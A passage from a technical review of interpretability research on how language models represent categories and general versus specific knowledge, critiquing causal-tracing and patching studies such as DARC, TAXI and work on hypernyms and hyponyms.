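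The swap worked best at the last token of the second noun, around layer 10 in Mistral and layers 10 to 20 in Gemma 2 9B. It also worked at the end of the prompt in later layers. It worked poorly at the first noun, but the model has not yet processed the second noun at that point, so we can't infer from this result where it stores categories.

Because the method involves training, it might succeed by learning an arbitrary trick. To check this, the researchers trained it to produce the irrelevant words "chart" and "view" instead of "Yes" and "No", which always worked less well.

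To separate category from similarity, they trained the swap on a balanced mix of pairs and then tested it on hard pairs only, meaning dissimilar members and similar non-members. With SPoSE as the measure, the best scores were:

| Model | Model's own accuracy | Swap, balanced pairs | Swap, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
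| Gemma 2 9B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

Accuracy fell by 17 or 18 points. If the swapped part represented only category membership, similarity should not have affected accuracy. The learned swap also did much worse on the hard pairs when the training pairs were consistent with either explanation. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that taxonomy and similarity are "fundamentally entangled" in these models.

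I think that is too strong. When similarity was measured by word sense, the drop on hard pairs was only 3 to 5 points, so the degree of entanglement depends heavily on the similarity measure. The swap is also about as accurate on balanced pairs as the model is by itself. If the model tends to answer "Yes" about bees, a swap that copies its internal answer will reproduce the mistake. The experiment locates that answer in the network but adds little independent evidence about what it is based on. A subspace that carries both kinds of information might still contain separate directions for each.

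The variable may not always be "B is a kind of A" either. That relation runs in one direction, but when the models were asked whether birds are daxable given that robins are, they switched from "Yes" to "No" for only 24% (Gemma 2 2B) to 49% (Gemma 2 9B) of the true pairs. Generalising from robins to birds is not absurd, and a different prompt raised the smaller Gemma's figure to 55%. Still, swapping the learned part at the second noun made the smaller Gemma answer "Yes" to most of the reversed questions tested, while the larger one did so for fewer than a tenth. In the smaller model, the learned part seems to represent something closer to "these two are related".

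These results don't neatly fit either prediction about the cobra. If models simply read properties off a stored category, penguins would inherit a property of birds as readily as robins do, and bees wouldn't inherit it at all. Storage by entity can't fully explain the results either, because the models have no stored value of "daxable" for any entity. The models generalise mainly by category, and similarity makes an entity more or less likely to inherit a property. They might also do both, using the category for new properties and recalling familiar ones, such as barking, from the entity.

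Another explanation for *TAXI*'s middling scores is that the model's internal state for an entity still resembles its states for similar entities after an edit. When an edit labels a cobra as a dog, the model may still represent it much like a python, which would favour scales and hissing. If so, edits between similar categories should be more consistent than edits between distant ones. Powell and colleagues do not break down their results this way, though the benchmark would allow it.

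### Categories made of nonsense words

Language models already have many associations with real categories such as cobras, which researchers can avoid by inventing categories. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) took a hierarchy of 110 real categories and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words. In their hardest test, the only fact about a category in the training documents was its parent, and the model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, had to infer everything that followed from it.

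This is property inheritance with no old property to override, and it was still very difficult for the fine-tuned model. Putting the documents in the prompt helped a good deal with other inferences but hardly at all with this one. So the failures in *TAXI* may not be due only to conflict with what the model had already learned. However, for their largest datasets, Lampinen and colleagues put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, so the one fact this inference needed may sometimes have been missing.

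Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, found more inheritance-like behaviour when categories emerged from repeated training. They added sentences about eight invented entities to the data for continued pre-training of two families of models, Pythia and OLMo 2. The sentences never named a category, but the properties that entities shared arranged the eight in a tree with three levels of branching. One entity also had an extra property, and they tested whether the model would extend it to that entity's nearest neighbour in the tree.

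In Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B, the extra property became more probable for the neighbour than comparable properties of more distant entities. This advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from training. They could also reconstruct the tree from the similarity of the entities' hidden states, perfectly in OLMo and almost perfectly in Pythia. These models therefore generalised by category without having seen a category label. If models learn about snakes in the same way, much of the contribution of "snake" may come from the similarity between the hidden states for cobras and pythons, which changing the label would not affect.

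The models also stored facts about individual entities, and the property was always more probable for the entity it was paired with than for that entity's neighbour. With the same training data, larger models generally memorised the individual facts faster and generalised less along the tree. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, and the result holds for a fixed amount of data, so it is weak evidence of how today's largest models balance memorising and generalising.

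Another experiment by Sobotka and colleagues comes closest to moving entities from one category to another. They trained a model on one grouping of entities, then on a second grouping of the same entities. Generalisation along the old grouping faded, but this is weak evidence of revision because it also faded when training on the entities stopped. The more informative result is that the model learned the second grouping less well than a model that had never seen the first. They attribute this to traces of the old categories in the entities' representations.

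Examples in the prompt were more effective. Pythia 1B and OLMo 2 1B generalised according to a different grouping after only a few repetitions of sentences that implied it. In *TAXI*, by contrast, a single sentence had to counter what Llama 2 had already learned about cobras.

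## Tracing facts about birds, dogs, organs and car parts in GPT-2

Crows, ravens and jays appear in similar kinds of text, so a language model might use the same layers to recall facts about all of them, and different layers for facts about car brakes. In 2024, Burger and colleagues tested this idea by tracing general statements in three sizes of GPT-2. Most of the statements are facts about kinds, such as "Pulmonary surfactant reduces surface tension in the alveoli". As a baseline, they traced the facts about individual entities that Meng and colleagues had used, in the same models.

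### 122,000 statements on 34 topics

The dataset, DARC (A Dataset for Related Concepts), has four groups of topics:

| Group | Topics | Statements | Completed correctly by GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 8 levels of biological classification, from the American crow to all eukaryotes | 27,157 | 23.0% |
| Dogs | 8 levels, from the domestic dog to all eukaryotes | 25,274 | 20.0% |
| Organs | 11 human organ systems | 39,976 | 21.6% |
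| Cars | 9 systems, such as braking and ignition | 36,366 | 20.7% |

Birds and dogs share their two broadest topics, animals and eukaryotes, which is why there are 34 topics and not 36.

GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote most of the statements, with a soft limit of 15 words each. In a second pass, it picked out the subject and answer of each statement. The researchers checked 850 statements by hand and found three that were vague or wrong.

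Each level of the classification leaves out the levels below it. In the bird group, for example, the statements about chordates (vertebrates and their close relatives) exclude birds. As a result, three of the eight "bird" topics are not about birds, and the levels differ less in generality than their names suggest. A statement filed under "chordates" could be about one kind of frog, which is no more general than a statement about the American crow.

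DARC does not specifically test category membership either. "The phrenic nerve controls the diaphragm's movement for breathing" counts as a fact about the respiratory system, but a model can complete it without assigning the phrenic nerve to any category. The study can still show whether facts on one topic depend on the same layers.

### Comparing the order of the layers

Burger and colleagues used the tracing procedure of Meng and colleagues, with noise on the subject. For each topic, they measured the average indirect effect of the MLP modules at the last subject token, and of the attention modules at the last token of the prompt. They then ranked the layers from most to least important and compared the rankings of different topics with a Spearman correlation:

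$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_l d_l^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here n is the number of layers and d is the difference between a layer's two ranks. The result is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose a model has five layers, which rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for braking and 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 for engines. The squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The correlation is high even though the most important layer differs between the two topics. The measure also ignores the size of the effects, so a nearly flat curve counts as much as one with a sharp peak.

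These are the average correlations for the MLP modules:

| Comparison | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within birds | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Within dogs | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Within cars | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Within organs | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Birds and dogs | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Birds and cars | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Birds and organs | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
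| Dogs and cars | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Dogs and organs | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Organs and cars | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Baseline and birds | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Baseline and dogs | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Baseline and cars | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Baseline and organs | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.18 |

(The text of the paper swaps the GPT-2 XL figures for organs and cars, 0.56 and 0.66.)

Burger and colleagues conclude that related categories depend on similar layers, especially in the biological groups. The GPT-2 XL column gives this some support. Bird topics resemble one another and dog topics much more than they resemble organs or cars, and they hardly resemble the baseline.

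But other results in the same column don't fit. Dog topics correlate slightly more with bird topics (0.79) than with other dog topics (0.76), and organ systems correlate more with car systems (0.66) than with other organ systems (0.56). If each category had its own characteristic layers, correlations should be highest within a category. At best, the results separate living things from organs and cars. Even the similarity between birds and dogs may come partly from shared content, because the chordates in the bird group can include mammals and those in the dog group can include birds.

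GPT-2 Medium shows no separation of topics. Its results for birds correlate as strongly with those for cars as with those for dogs, at 0.91, and all other correlations within DARC are between 0.88 and 0.92.

The figures for GPT-2 Large are harder to use because they appear to contain a copying error. The correlations within birds, dogs and cars are identical to those groups' correlations with the baseline, and the two figures for organs differ by only one digit (0.35 and 0.55). If the figures are right, they contradict the conclusion, because bird topics would correlate much more strongly with dog topics (0.76) than with one another (0.51).

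The high correlations are also weaker evidence than they seem. If the researchers kept the usual ten-layer windows, neighbouring points on a curve would share nine layers. This would smooth the curves, so a correlation over 48 layers would rest on far fewer than 48 independent measurements. In GPT-2 Medium, each window would cover over 40% of the model's 24 layers, which may be why nearly all the curves correlate at about 0.9.

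A useful check would be to split the statements on one topic into two random halves and correlate the results. If two halves of the crow statements correlate at only 0.8, then the correlation of 0.82 within birds is as high as the method can produce. If they correlate at 0.98, the topics within birds really differ.

### Where the effects peak

In GPT-2 XL, the MLP effect for the baseline peaks at layer 17, as in the original study by Meng and colleagues. Every topic in DARC peaks earlier, somewhere between layers 0 and 16. For the two biological groups, the peaks are:

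| Level | Bird group | Dog group |
|---|---|---|
| Species | American crow: 5 | Domestic dog: 16 |
| Genus | *Corvus*: 4 | *Canis*: 5 |
| Family (a suborder for dogs) | Corvidae: 16 | Caniformia: 15 |
| Order | Passeriformes: 5 | Carnivora: 15 |
| Class | Birds: 15 | Mammals: 15 |
| Phylum | Other chordates: 15 | Other chordates: 5 |
| Kingdom | Other animals: 5 | Other animals: 5 |
| Domain | Other eukaryotes: 11 | Other eukaryotes: 11 |

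The peak layer does not rise or fall steadily as categories become more general. The peaks for the two species are 11 layers apart, and the peak for the genus *Corvus* is 12 layers from that of its family. Burger and colleagues also found no such order, and no distinct region for any one topic.

The peaks for all 34 topics form two clusters. Twenty-two are at layers 0 to 5, including 17 at layer 5, and nine are at layers 14 to 16, close to the baseline. Only three fall in between. One explanation is that many of the curves have two humps of similar height, so a small change in either one moves the peak by ten layers. That would fit the bird results, where the rankings for Corvidae, Passeriformes and birds in general are highly similar but the peaks are at layers 16, 5 and 15.

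The early hump may have little to do with knowledge of kinds. Zhang and Nanda also saw large effects in the first three layers when they traced facts about entities in GPT-2 XL. They attribute these effects to the first MLP module, which strongly influences GPT-2's output whatever the task. They used windows of five layers. With windows of ten, the same module would affect the curve up to layer 4 or 5, depending on which side of the centre the extra layer falls. Most DARC topics peak in that range.

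In GPT-2 Large, the baseline and nearly all the DARC topics peak at layer 5. In GPT-2 Medium, the baseline also peaks at layer 5, and the topics peak at layers 3 to 5. The gap between facts about kinds and facts about entities is therefore large only in GPT-2 XL, and even there, single facts about entities can peak early. When Benz and colleagues traced Elon Musk's birthplace in that model, they found a peak at layer 7.

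The peak at layer 17 is sensitive to the method. Zhang and Nanda found that adding noise to the subject in GPT-2 XL produced a peak two to five times as high as swapping the subject for a similar one, and with swaps the middle layers barely stood out. Restoring ten layers together also gave a peak 1.59 times as high as the sum of their separate effects. Repeating the DARC experiment with swaps might therefore show a much smaller contrast with the baseline.

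In GPT-2 XL, attention peaks late for every topic, at layers 25 to 31 for the DARC topics and at layer 31 for the baseline. The correlations for attention show no clear grouping by topic. Organs, for instance, correlate more strongly with the baseline (0.68) than with cars (0.48). Tracing finds late attention at the last token for most prompts, so this result is weak evidence about kinds in particular.

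### Sentence style and easy last words

In all three models, the DARC topics resemble one another more than most of them resemble the baseline. Either the kind of knowledge or the way the sentences are written might explain this. A chatbot wrote all the DARC statements from the same instructions, while the baseline uses short templates. The subjects also differ, because a person's or company's name is often a string of rarer tokens that the model must first combine, unlike a common word such as "lungs". That alone could shift the early site to higher layers for named entities.

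The choice of answers is a more serious problem. The instructions for formatting the statements allowed the answer to be either the object of the fact or the last word of the sentence. In the worked example, the prompt is "The first bronchi to branch from the trachea are the right and left main", and "bronchi" is both the marked subject and the answer. The model can therefore answer correctly by repeating a word from the prompt. Noise on the subject destroys the word that the model would copy, and restoring an early state at that word would bring it back. The trace would then peak early even though the model had recalled nothing about bronchi.

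Other statements end in a word that is easy to guess from the words just before it, such as "fitness" after "Breathing efficiency varies with physical" or "space" after "air collects in the pleural". Tracing requires the model to complete a statement correctly, so only about a fifth of the statements qualified, or roughly 26,000 in GPT-2 XL. This selection probably favours easy endings. It may also have affected some topics more than others, since the share that qualified ranged from 11% for the domestic dog to 31% for the chordates in the bird group.

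In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) sorted the completions of GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models by how the model probably arrived at them. Memorised facts produced the familiar MLP peak in the middle layers at the last subject token, but ordinary sentence completions did not. In GPT-2 XL, blocking attention to the subject cut the probability of a memorised fact by up to 80%, but that of an ordinary completion by only 7%. The late MLP modules at the last token of the prompt mattered much more for ordinary completions, and Burger and colleagues did not focus on MLP modules at that position.

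Saynova and colleagues collected ordinary completions by taking Wikipedia sentences and discarding those whose next word began with a capital letter or a number. Answers such as "fitness", "space" and "lungs" would pass that filter. If many of the traced DARC statements are of this type, the middle-layer peak would shrink, leaving the early hump highest, which is roughly the pattern in GPT-2 XL.

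This can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary completions should barely depend on the subject. In GPT-2 XL, the peak MLP effects for the DARC topics range from 3.1 percentage points for car frames and bodies to 14.2 for the American crow, compared with 5.6 for the baseline. These effects are small, but many are larger than the baseline's, so the subject clearly matters for some of the statements. Copied subjects could account for part of the effect and real recall for the rest. Counting the answers that already appear in their prompts would help separate the two.

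The baseline also includes correct answers that the model probably didn't recall. Saynova and colleagues examined the 1,209 CounterFact facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. They judged that 510 probably rely on shortcuts, such as guessing a nationality from a name, and that 365 concern subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised.

A fairer comparison would use the same style for both types of fact. The same chatbot could write 15-word sentences about named publishers and about publishers in general. The researchers could then keep only the answers that do not appear in the prompt and that the model fails to predict once the subject is removed. If the facts about kinds still peaked earlier, the type of knowledge would be a much better explanation.

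### Other tests of general statements

An earlier study found a similar early peak with a different method. In *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023) had GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL judge whether statements such as "Soil absorbs oil" were true. Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 XL was right 51% of the time on one of their two datasets, close to chance, and the traces showed no pattern. After fine-tuning, it was right 77% of the time, and the MLP effect at the last subject token peaked at layer 5. Gupta and colleagues conclude that common-sense judgements depend on earlier layers than facts about entities do.

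The agreement with DARC on layer 5 is suggestive, but GPT-2's first MLP module may explain this result too. The agreement also does not extend to GPT-2 Large, where the peak was at layer 8 for these judgements and at layer 5 for most DARC topics. Fine-tuning might have created the mechanism that the researchers traced, since the model could not do the task before fine-tuning.

Their most useful result for this question came from repeating the tracing with noise on the verb and then on the object. In GPT-2 XL, with the same statements and task, the peak was at layer 5 for both the subject and the verb but at layer 12 for the object. Moving the noise to the object shifted the peak by seven layers, more than half the distance between DARC's most common peak and the baseline.

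The best place to edit also varied. Gupta and colleagues used a version of MEMIT to correct wrong judgements in GPT-2 XL and tested the settings on new statements. On one dataset, edits at the verb raised the F1 score, a combined measure of accuracy, from 76 to 92, while edits at the subject raised it to 85. On the other dataset, edits at the object worked best and edits at the verb worked worst. The subject may therefore not have the special role in general statements that it has in facts about entities, and a study that traces only the subject could miss much of what the model uses.

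*Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs* (2024) reports a different pattern, in which general knowledge is spread over early and middle MLP modules and most attention layers. But it tests a different kind of knowledge, since most of its printed examples concern people and events, such as what someone about to get married wants. The answers average 16 tokens, and the researchers used ratings of how close the model's text was to the target instead of the probability of the answer. Any of these differences could make the trace more diffuse.

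Related categories might also share parts of a model without having layers of their own. A ranking of whole layers, like the one used for DARC, could not detect this kind of overlap. An appendix to *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which Gemma 2 2B had to name the class, order and family of 26 animals. The researchers looked for groups of features, meaning recurring patterns in the model's internal activity, that affected each answer. For a given animal, the group for its class was generally contained in the group for its order, which was contained in the group for its family. Clustering the animals by the features they shared recovered their classes very accurately, with some notable mistakes for orders and families. The evidence is preliminary, and the researchers left the experiment out of the main paper because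 Gemma got the answers wrong fairly often.

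## Whether specific concepts take effect in earlier layers than general ones

In GPT-2, the layer where tracing effects peaked did not rise or fall steadily as the category widened from crows to animals. *Conceptual Hierarchies within LLMs* (Almeida, Zhu and Ning, 2026) reports such an order in six newer models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Specific concepts (hyponyms) such as "soda" tended to take effect in earlier layers than the general concepts above them (hypernyms), such as "beverage".

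The conclusion is about categories, but the prompts test only facts about kinds, such as the colour of turmeric, and not which category something belongs to.

### Putting turmeric in place of a cherry

Almeida and colleagues sampled nouns for animals, food and trees from WordNet, a database that links English words to more general and more specific ones. They used Grok-3, xAI's language model, to arrange the nouns in hierarchies and write the prompts. The dataset has 892 source prompts and 241 concepts in 30 sub-hierarchies, each with one general concept and the more specific ones directly below it. One person checked all of it, and fewer than 4% of the answers needed correcting.

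One patch works like this:

1. The model processes the source prompt, "A yellow spice from a root is called turmeric". The researchers save the state at "turmeric" in every layer.
2. The model processes the target prompt, "The color of a cherry is". The researchers note its raw score for "yellow".
3. The model processes the target prompt again, but at one layer the researchers overwrite the state at "cherry" with the state at "turmeric" from the same layer. The indirect effect of that layer is the rise in the score for "yellow".

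They repeat the third step at every layer. If the source noun has several tokens, they average its states and copy the average into every token of the target noun.

### The centre of gravity

The researchers gave each noun a single position by adapting a measure from *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019). Tenney and colleagues trained classifiers to label grammar and meaning from BERT's internal states, and each classifier learned how much weight to give each layer. A task's *centre of gravity* was the average layer, calculated using those weights. It was lower for parts of speech than for semantic roles (who did what to whom).

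Almeida and colleagues use the patching effects as weights instead. They take the five layers with the largest effects and compute

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\Delta_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{5} e^{\Delta_j}}, \qquad \text{centre of gravity} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,\ell_i$$

where Δᵢ is the effect at layer ℓᵢ. Here is an invented example:

| Layer | Effect | e to the power of the effect | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.413 |
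| 9 | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.251 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.152 |
| 11 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.092 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.092 |

Multiplying each layer by its weight and adding up gives a centre of about 9.2.

Because of the exponential, the centre depends on the size of the effects as well as how they are spread over the layers. Multiplying every effect in the table by five would move the centre to 8.1, close to the strongest layer, while dividing every effect by ten would move it to 9.9, close to the plain average of 10. Two nouns could therefore depend on the same layers in the same proportions and still get different centres.

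In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) trained classifiers to recognise relations between words, including hypernymy and hyponymy, at each layer of three models. They then calculated the average layer for each relation, weighted by classifier accuracy. This average was near the middle of the model for every relation, and the layers with the highest accuracy followed no consistent order. But accuracy differed by only a few points between layers, and when accuracy is nearly the same at every layer, the weighted average is always near the middle.

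### Results by model and category

The position of a concept is the mean of the centres of the nouns grouped under it. Almeida and colleagues compared each general concept with each of the concepts directly below it and counted how often the specific one had the lower centre (in per cent):

| Model | Animals | Food | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 62.0 | 71.4 | 22.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 52.8 | 67.3 | 57.8 |
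| Gemma 2 9B | 66.9 | 73.5 | 88.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.0 | 77.6 | 77.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74.0 | 75.5 | 75.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 50.4 | 63.3 | 68.9 |

The paper's summary range for how often the specific concept came first, 61% to 78%, covers 12 of the 18 combinations. The clearest exceptions are animals in Qwen, where the order was no better than chance, and trees in Llama 2, where the general concept usually came first.

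The researchers used a binomial test to check whether hyponyms came first more often than chance would predict, and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to also take the size of the differences into account. At the 5% level, the binomial test was significant in 14 of the 18 combinations and the Wilcoxon test in 16.

Both tests can detect hyponyms coming first, but not the reverse order. The p-value for trees in Llama 2 is 0.999 because the order was mostly reversed. The percentages for trees correspond to whole numbers out of 45, so the general concept came first in 35 of 45 comparisons, and a test for the opposite order would have been highly significant. This result is also the least stable. Using the top three, seven or ten layers instead of five barely changed how the centres ranked for most combinations (correlations of about 0.9 or higher), but for trees in Llama 2 the correlations were only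 0.64 to 0.72.

More seriously, the tests treat the comparisons as independent, but the 45 comparisons for trees involve only six general concepts. If one of these has a high centre, all seven or eight concepts below it will probably count as earlier. That could explain why trees produced both the lowest and the highest figures in the table. Almeida and colleagues suggest instead that trees are unusual because their hierarchy is flatter, but a flat hierarchy should push the figures towards 50% rather than to both extremes.

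Averaging alone could make specific concepts come first in most comparisons. Suppose that five nouns in six have their centre at layer 8 and the sixth has its centre at layer 20, regardless of how general they are. A concept that averages eight nouns will usually include a late one, while a concept that averages two usually won't. The concept with two nouns would then have the earlier average in about 62% of comparisons, counting ties as half. The general concepts in this dataset probably average more nouns, since they have about seven direct hyponyms each, while the dataset has fewer than four source prompts per concept overall. The researchers note that the Wilcoxon test assumes symmetrical differences, and such a skew would break that assumption.

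Shuffling the nouns among the concepts while keeping the group sizes the same would test for both problems. If "hyponyms" still came first in 60% or more of the shuffled comparisons, the result would be weak evidence about generality.

### Inconsistent results for attention heads

Almeida and colleagues also patched single attention heads, replacing the content that each head can pass on from the noun. They counted a head as storing the noun if its effect was more than three standard deviations above the median. They then determined a concept's position from the number of such heads in each layer.

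The share of cases in which hyponyms came first ranged from 0% (trees in Mistral) to 80% (animals in Mistral), and the result was significant in only 6 of the 18 combinations. The researchers also tested whether each concept's centre was lower when calculated from attention heads than from whole layers. It was significantly lower in 8 combinations. In the other 10, the p-value was above 0.999, which in a one-sided test means that the attention centre was clearly higher.

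They conclude that models spread concepts across many heads, so any single head has little effect. That may be right, but an unreliable measure would produce the same pattern. The two centres are also hard to compare, because one depends on the number of heads and the other on the size of effects. As they say, patching several heads together would be a better test.

### What the patch can locate

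A noun's state in an early layer mostly identifies the noun, so overwriting "cherry" with "turmeric" at layer 3 is much like typing a different word. The layers above can then supply turmeric's colour, wherever the model stores it. The swap should fail in late layers, as Agarwal's did, once the model has moved the information to the end of the prompt. The centre of gravity describes the range of layers in which the swap works, so it is poor evidence of where a concept is stored.

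The label "general concept" is also misleading. The position of "spice", for example, would be an average over turmeric and the other nouns listed under it, not the result of patching in the word "spice". Judging by the instructions the researchers gave Grok-3, a prompt about the word "spice" would count towards the position of a broader concept such as "food". The comparison is therefore between two groups of nouns rather than between a category and its members.

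The patch would miss much of the knowledge of categories anyway. Turmeric and cherries are both foods, so swapping one for the other can't show where the model represents that they are foods.

Another difficulty is that the source prompt sometimes contains the answer. In "A yellow spice from a root is called turmeric", attention can carry "yellow" to the final word. The patch would then transfer a word from the prompt rather than something the model knew about turmeric. Other source prompts avoid this. For example, one describes a bagel as round bread with a hole, and the answer is "brown". The researchers do not separate the two types of prompt.

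Almeida and colleagues present their method as an example of the word swaps that Zhang and Nanda recommend, but the turmeric and cherry prompts differ in their whole wording, not just in one noun. Their measure is also less specific than the usual logit difference because it tracks the score for "yellow" alone instead of comparing it with the score for "red". Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a single score can pick up components that raise the scores of many words.

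The result could still reveal something about the order of processing. If specific nouns really have lower centres, either their states become usable sooner or the model stops using them sooner. Neither would mean that the model stores "soda" in an earlier layer than "beverage". The researchers report how often the specific concept came first, but not by how many layers.

### Explanations for the exceptions

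Almeida and colleagues offer several reasons why a hyponym might take effect in later layers than its hypernym. A model might spread a concept over many layers, which would add noise to the centre of gravity. The two concepts might be almost equally general, or the model might treat them as unrelated. They might also occur in different contexts in the training data.

The researchers tested only one explanation, word frequency. They counted the nouns in the Brown corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English from 1961, and left out trees because most tree names did not occur in it. Frequency was significantly associated with the order in 6 of the remaining 12 combinations. In four of those six, the hyponyms that came after their hypernyms were the more frequent ones, and the other two showed the opposite. The researchers call the association weak, and it's hard to conclude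 more from such mixed results.

The number of tokens in a name might also matter, and rare names tend to have more. In the earliest layers, the model has not yet combined a noun's tokens, so their average represents the noun poorly and the patch may not work until later layers. Repeating the analysis with only single-token nouns would remove this problem.

### Harder tasks and deeper layers

Almeida and colleagues see their result as consistent with *Exploring Concept Depth* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which concludes that models need deeper layers for more complex concepts. In that study, a "concept" is a classification task, such as judging whether a statement is true, whether a film review is positive or whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it.

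Jin and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Qwen families on nine datasets. At every layer they trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a label from the model's internal state. A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can read the information from that layer, but not that the model uses it.

These are the results for five of the datasets in Llama 2 7B (in per cent). The last column is the average accuracy of three chat models that answered the same questions directly.

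| Dataset | Example | Probe, first layer | Probe, a quarter of the way up | Probe, halfway up | Chat models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Tokyo is in Japan | 48.7 | 93.0 | 99.7 | 92.0 |
| CounterFact | Kanata South Ward is in Wisconsin (false) | 49.3 | 68.4 | 79.7 | 71.3 |
| CommonClaim | A chicken has two right wings (false) | 74.0 | 73.6 | 75.3 | 64.9 |
| StrategyQA | Do hamsters provide food for any animals? | 58.4 | 65.7 | 74.0 | 69.7 |
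| Coinflip | Is the coin still heads up? | 54.5 | 61.5 | 91.5 | 59.2 |

The probe for the Cities dataset was almost perfect by the middle of the model, while the probes for CounterFact and StrategyQA improved more slowly and never became as accurate. Jin and colleagues class CounterFact, StrategyQA and Coinflip as complex and the other six datasets, including Cities, as easy.

That classification is partly circular. The researchers call a dataset easy if probes succeed in early or middle layers, so easy datasets can be expected to need fewer layers. The chat models' accuracy is a more independent measure of difficulty, but it does not always match their classification. CommonClaim was the second hardest dataset for the chat models, but the researchers class it as easy because the probe's accuracy levelled off early.

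The early plateau for CommonClaim is misleading. Most of its statements have the same label, so a probe that almost always gives that label is about 74% accurate. The probe for Llama 2 7B did improve with depth when measured by F1 score, which is low when a probe rarely identifies the less common label. Its F1 score rose from 0.03 at the first layer to 0.44 a quarter of the way up and 0.48 halfway up.

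CommonClaim includes facts about kinds, such as salmon returning to the place where they were born, while Cities and CounterFact are about named entities. The F1 scores do not support the conclusion, suggested by the accuracy curves, that general facts become readable in earlier layers than facts about individuals.

### Why difficulty is not generality

A general concept covers more things than a specific one. A difficult question is one that a model often gets wrong or needs more processing to answer. Generality and difficulty can vary separately, and either might affect the layer at which a concept takes effect.

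Cities and CounterFact show how much difficulty alone can matter. Both test facts about individual entities, and the paper gives the same sentence about Tokyo as an example from each. Yet a quarter of the way up the layers of Llama 2 7B, the probe results for the two datasets differed by 25 percentage points. If two sets of facts about named entities can differ this much, a difference between general and specific concepts is not enough to show that generality is the cause.

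The layer at which a prediction emerges can vary even within one answer. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025), four models completed factual prompts such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in". When the answer had several tokens, as in "New York City", the first token typically emerged in much later layers than the rest. All the tokens belong to the same fact, but "York" is easy to predict after "New".

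General questions are sometimes harder for models and sometimes easier. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) gave models ten examples of an Italian category and asked for its name. The models did better with specific categories such as "fir" than with broad ones such as "plant", even though there were 187 specific categories to choose from and only 12 broad ones. The researchers suggest that the examples appear more often with the specific name in the training data. In Hochman and colleagues' experiments, however, some broad relations needed fewer layers than specific ones. Wang, Zhao and colleagues traced general rules of mathematics and physics to early layers, whereas Almeida and colleagues report the reverse order for nouns.

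An uncontrolled factor can reverse the apparent order of layers. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, re-examined the order of tasks that Tenney and colleagues had found in BERT, taking into account how much text the model had to consider in each example. At every length, parsing the links between words depended on lower layers than recognising names. But when the parsing examples were long and the name examples short, parsing appeared to depend on higher layers. By varying the mix of lengths, the researchers could produce 196 different rankings of seven tasks.

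Difficulty could have the same effect in the study of hypernyms and hyponyms. Fruit in general has no typical colour, unlike limes. If models are less certain about the properties of general nouns, the patching effects may be smaller or depend on later layers, and either could raise the centre of gravity. Almeida and colleagues do not report how well the models knew the answers, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

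A fairer test would ask about the category directly and use the same noun for the specific and general concepts. Patching "turmeric" into "A hammer is a type of" should make both "spice" and "food" more likely and "tool" less likely. The researchers could then compare the layers at which each answer becomes more likely relative to "tool", using only nouns for which the model is equally confident in both answers. If "spice" still took effect before "food", generality would be a much more plausible cause.

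## Tracing general rules and their numerical instances

Mathematical rules and worked examples of them are another case of general and particular knowledge. In April 2026, Wang, Zhao and colleagues compared the two by causal tracing and concluded that models store general statements of a rule in early layers and numerical instances of it in middle layers.

The study tests rules and their numerical instances rather than category membership or facts about entities, so its results may not carry over to publishers and presses. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so a model can work out from this rule that the geometric mean of 16 and 9 is √(16 × 9) = 12, even if it has never seen the example. But it can't work out that Faber and Faber is a publisher just from knowing what a publisher is. The study is still relevant because it comes closer than most tracing studies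 to testing one piece of knowledge in both a general and a particular form.

### The geometric mean in three forms

The researchers built a dataset, RuleEdit-200, by extending an earlier benchmark of 80 geometry rules to 200 rules of mathematics and introductory physics. They kept only rules that fit on one line. Google's model Gemini wrote the samples from a template, and one person checked them. Each rule has a formula, a description and a numerical instance, and each also has a false version for the editing experiments:

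| Form | Prompt for tracing | True answer | False version for editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | The formula for the geometric mean of a and b is | sqrt(a * b) | √(a + b) |
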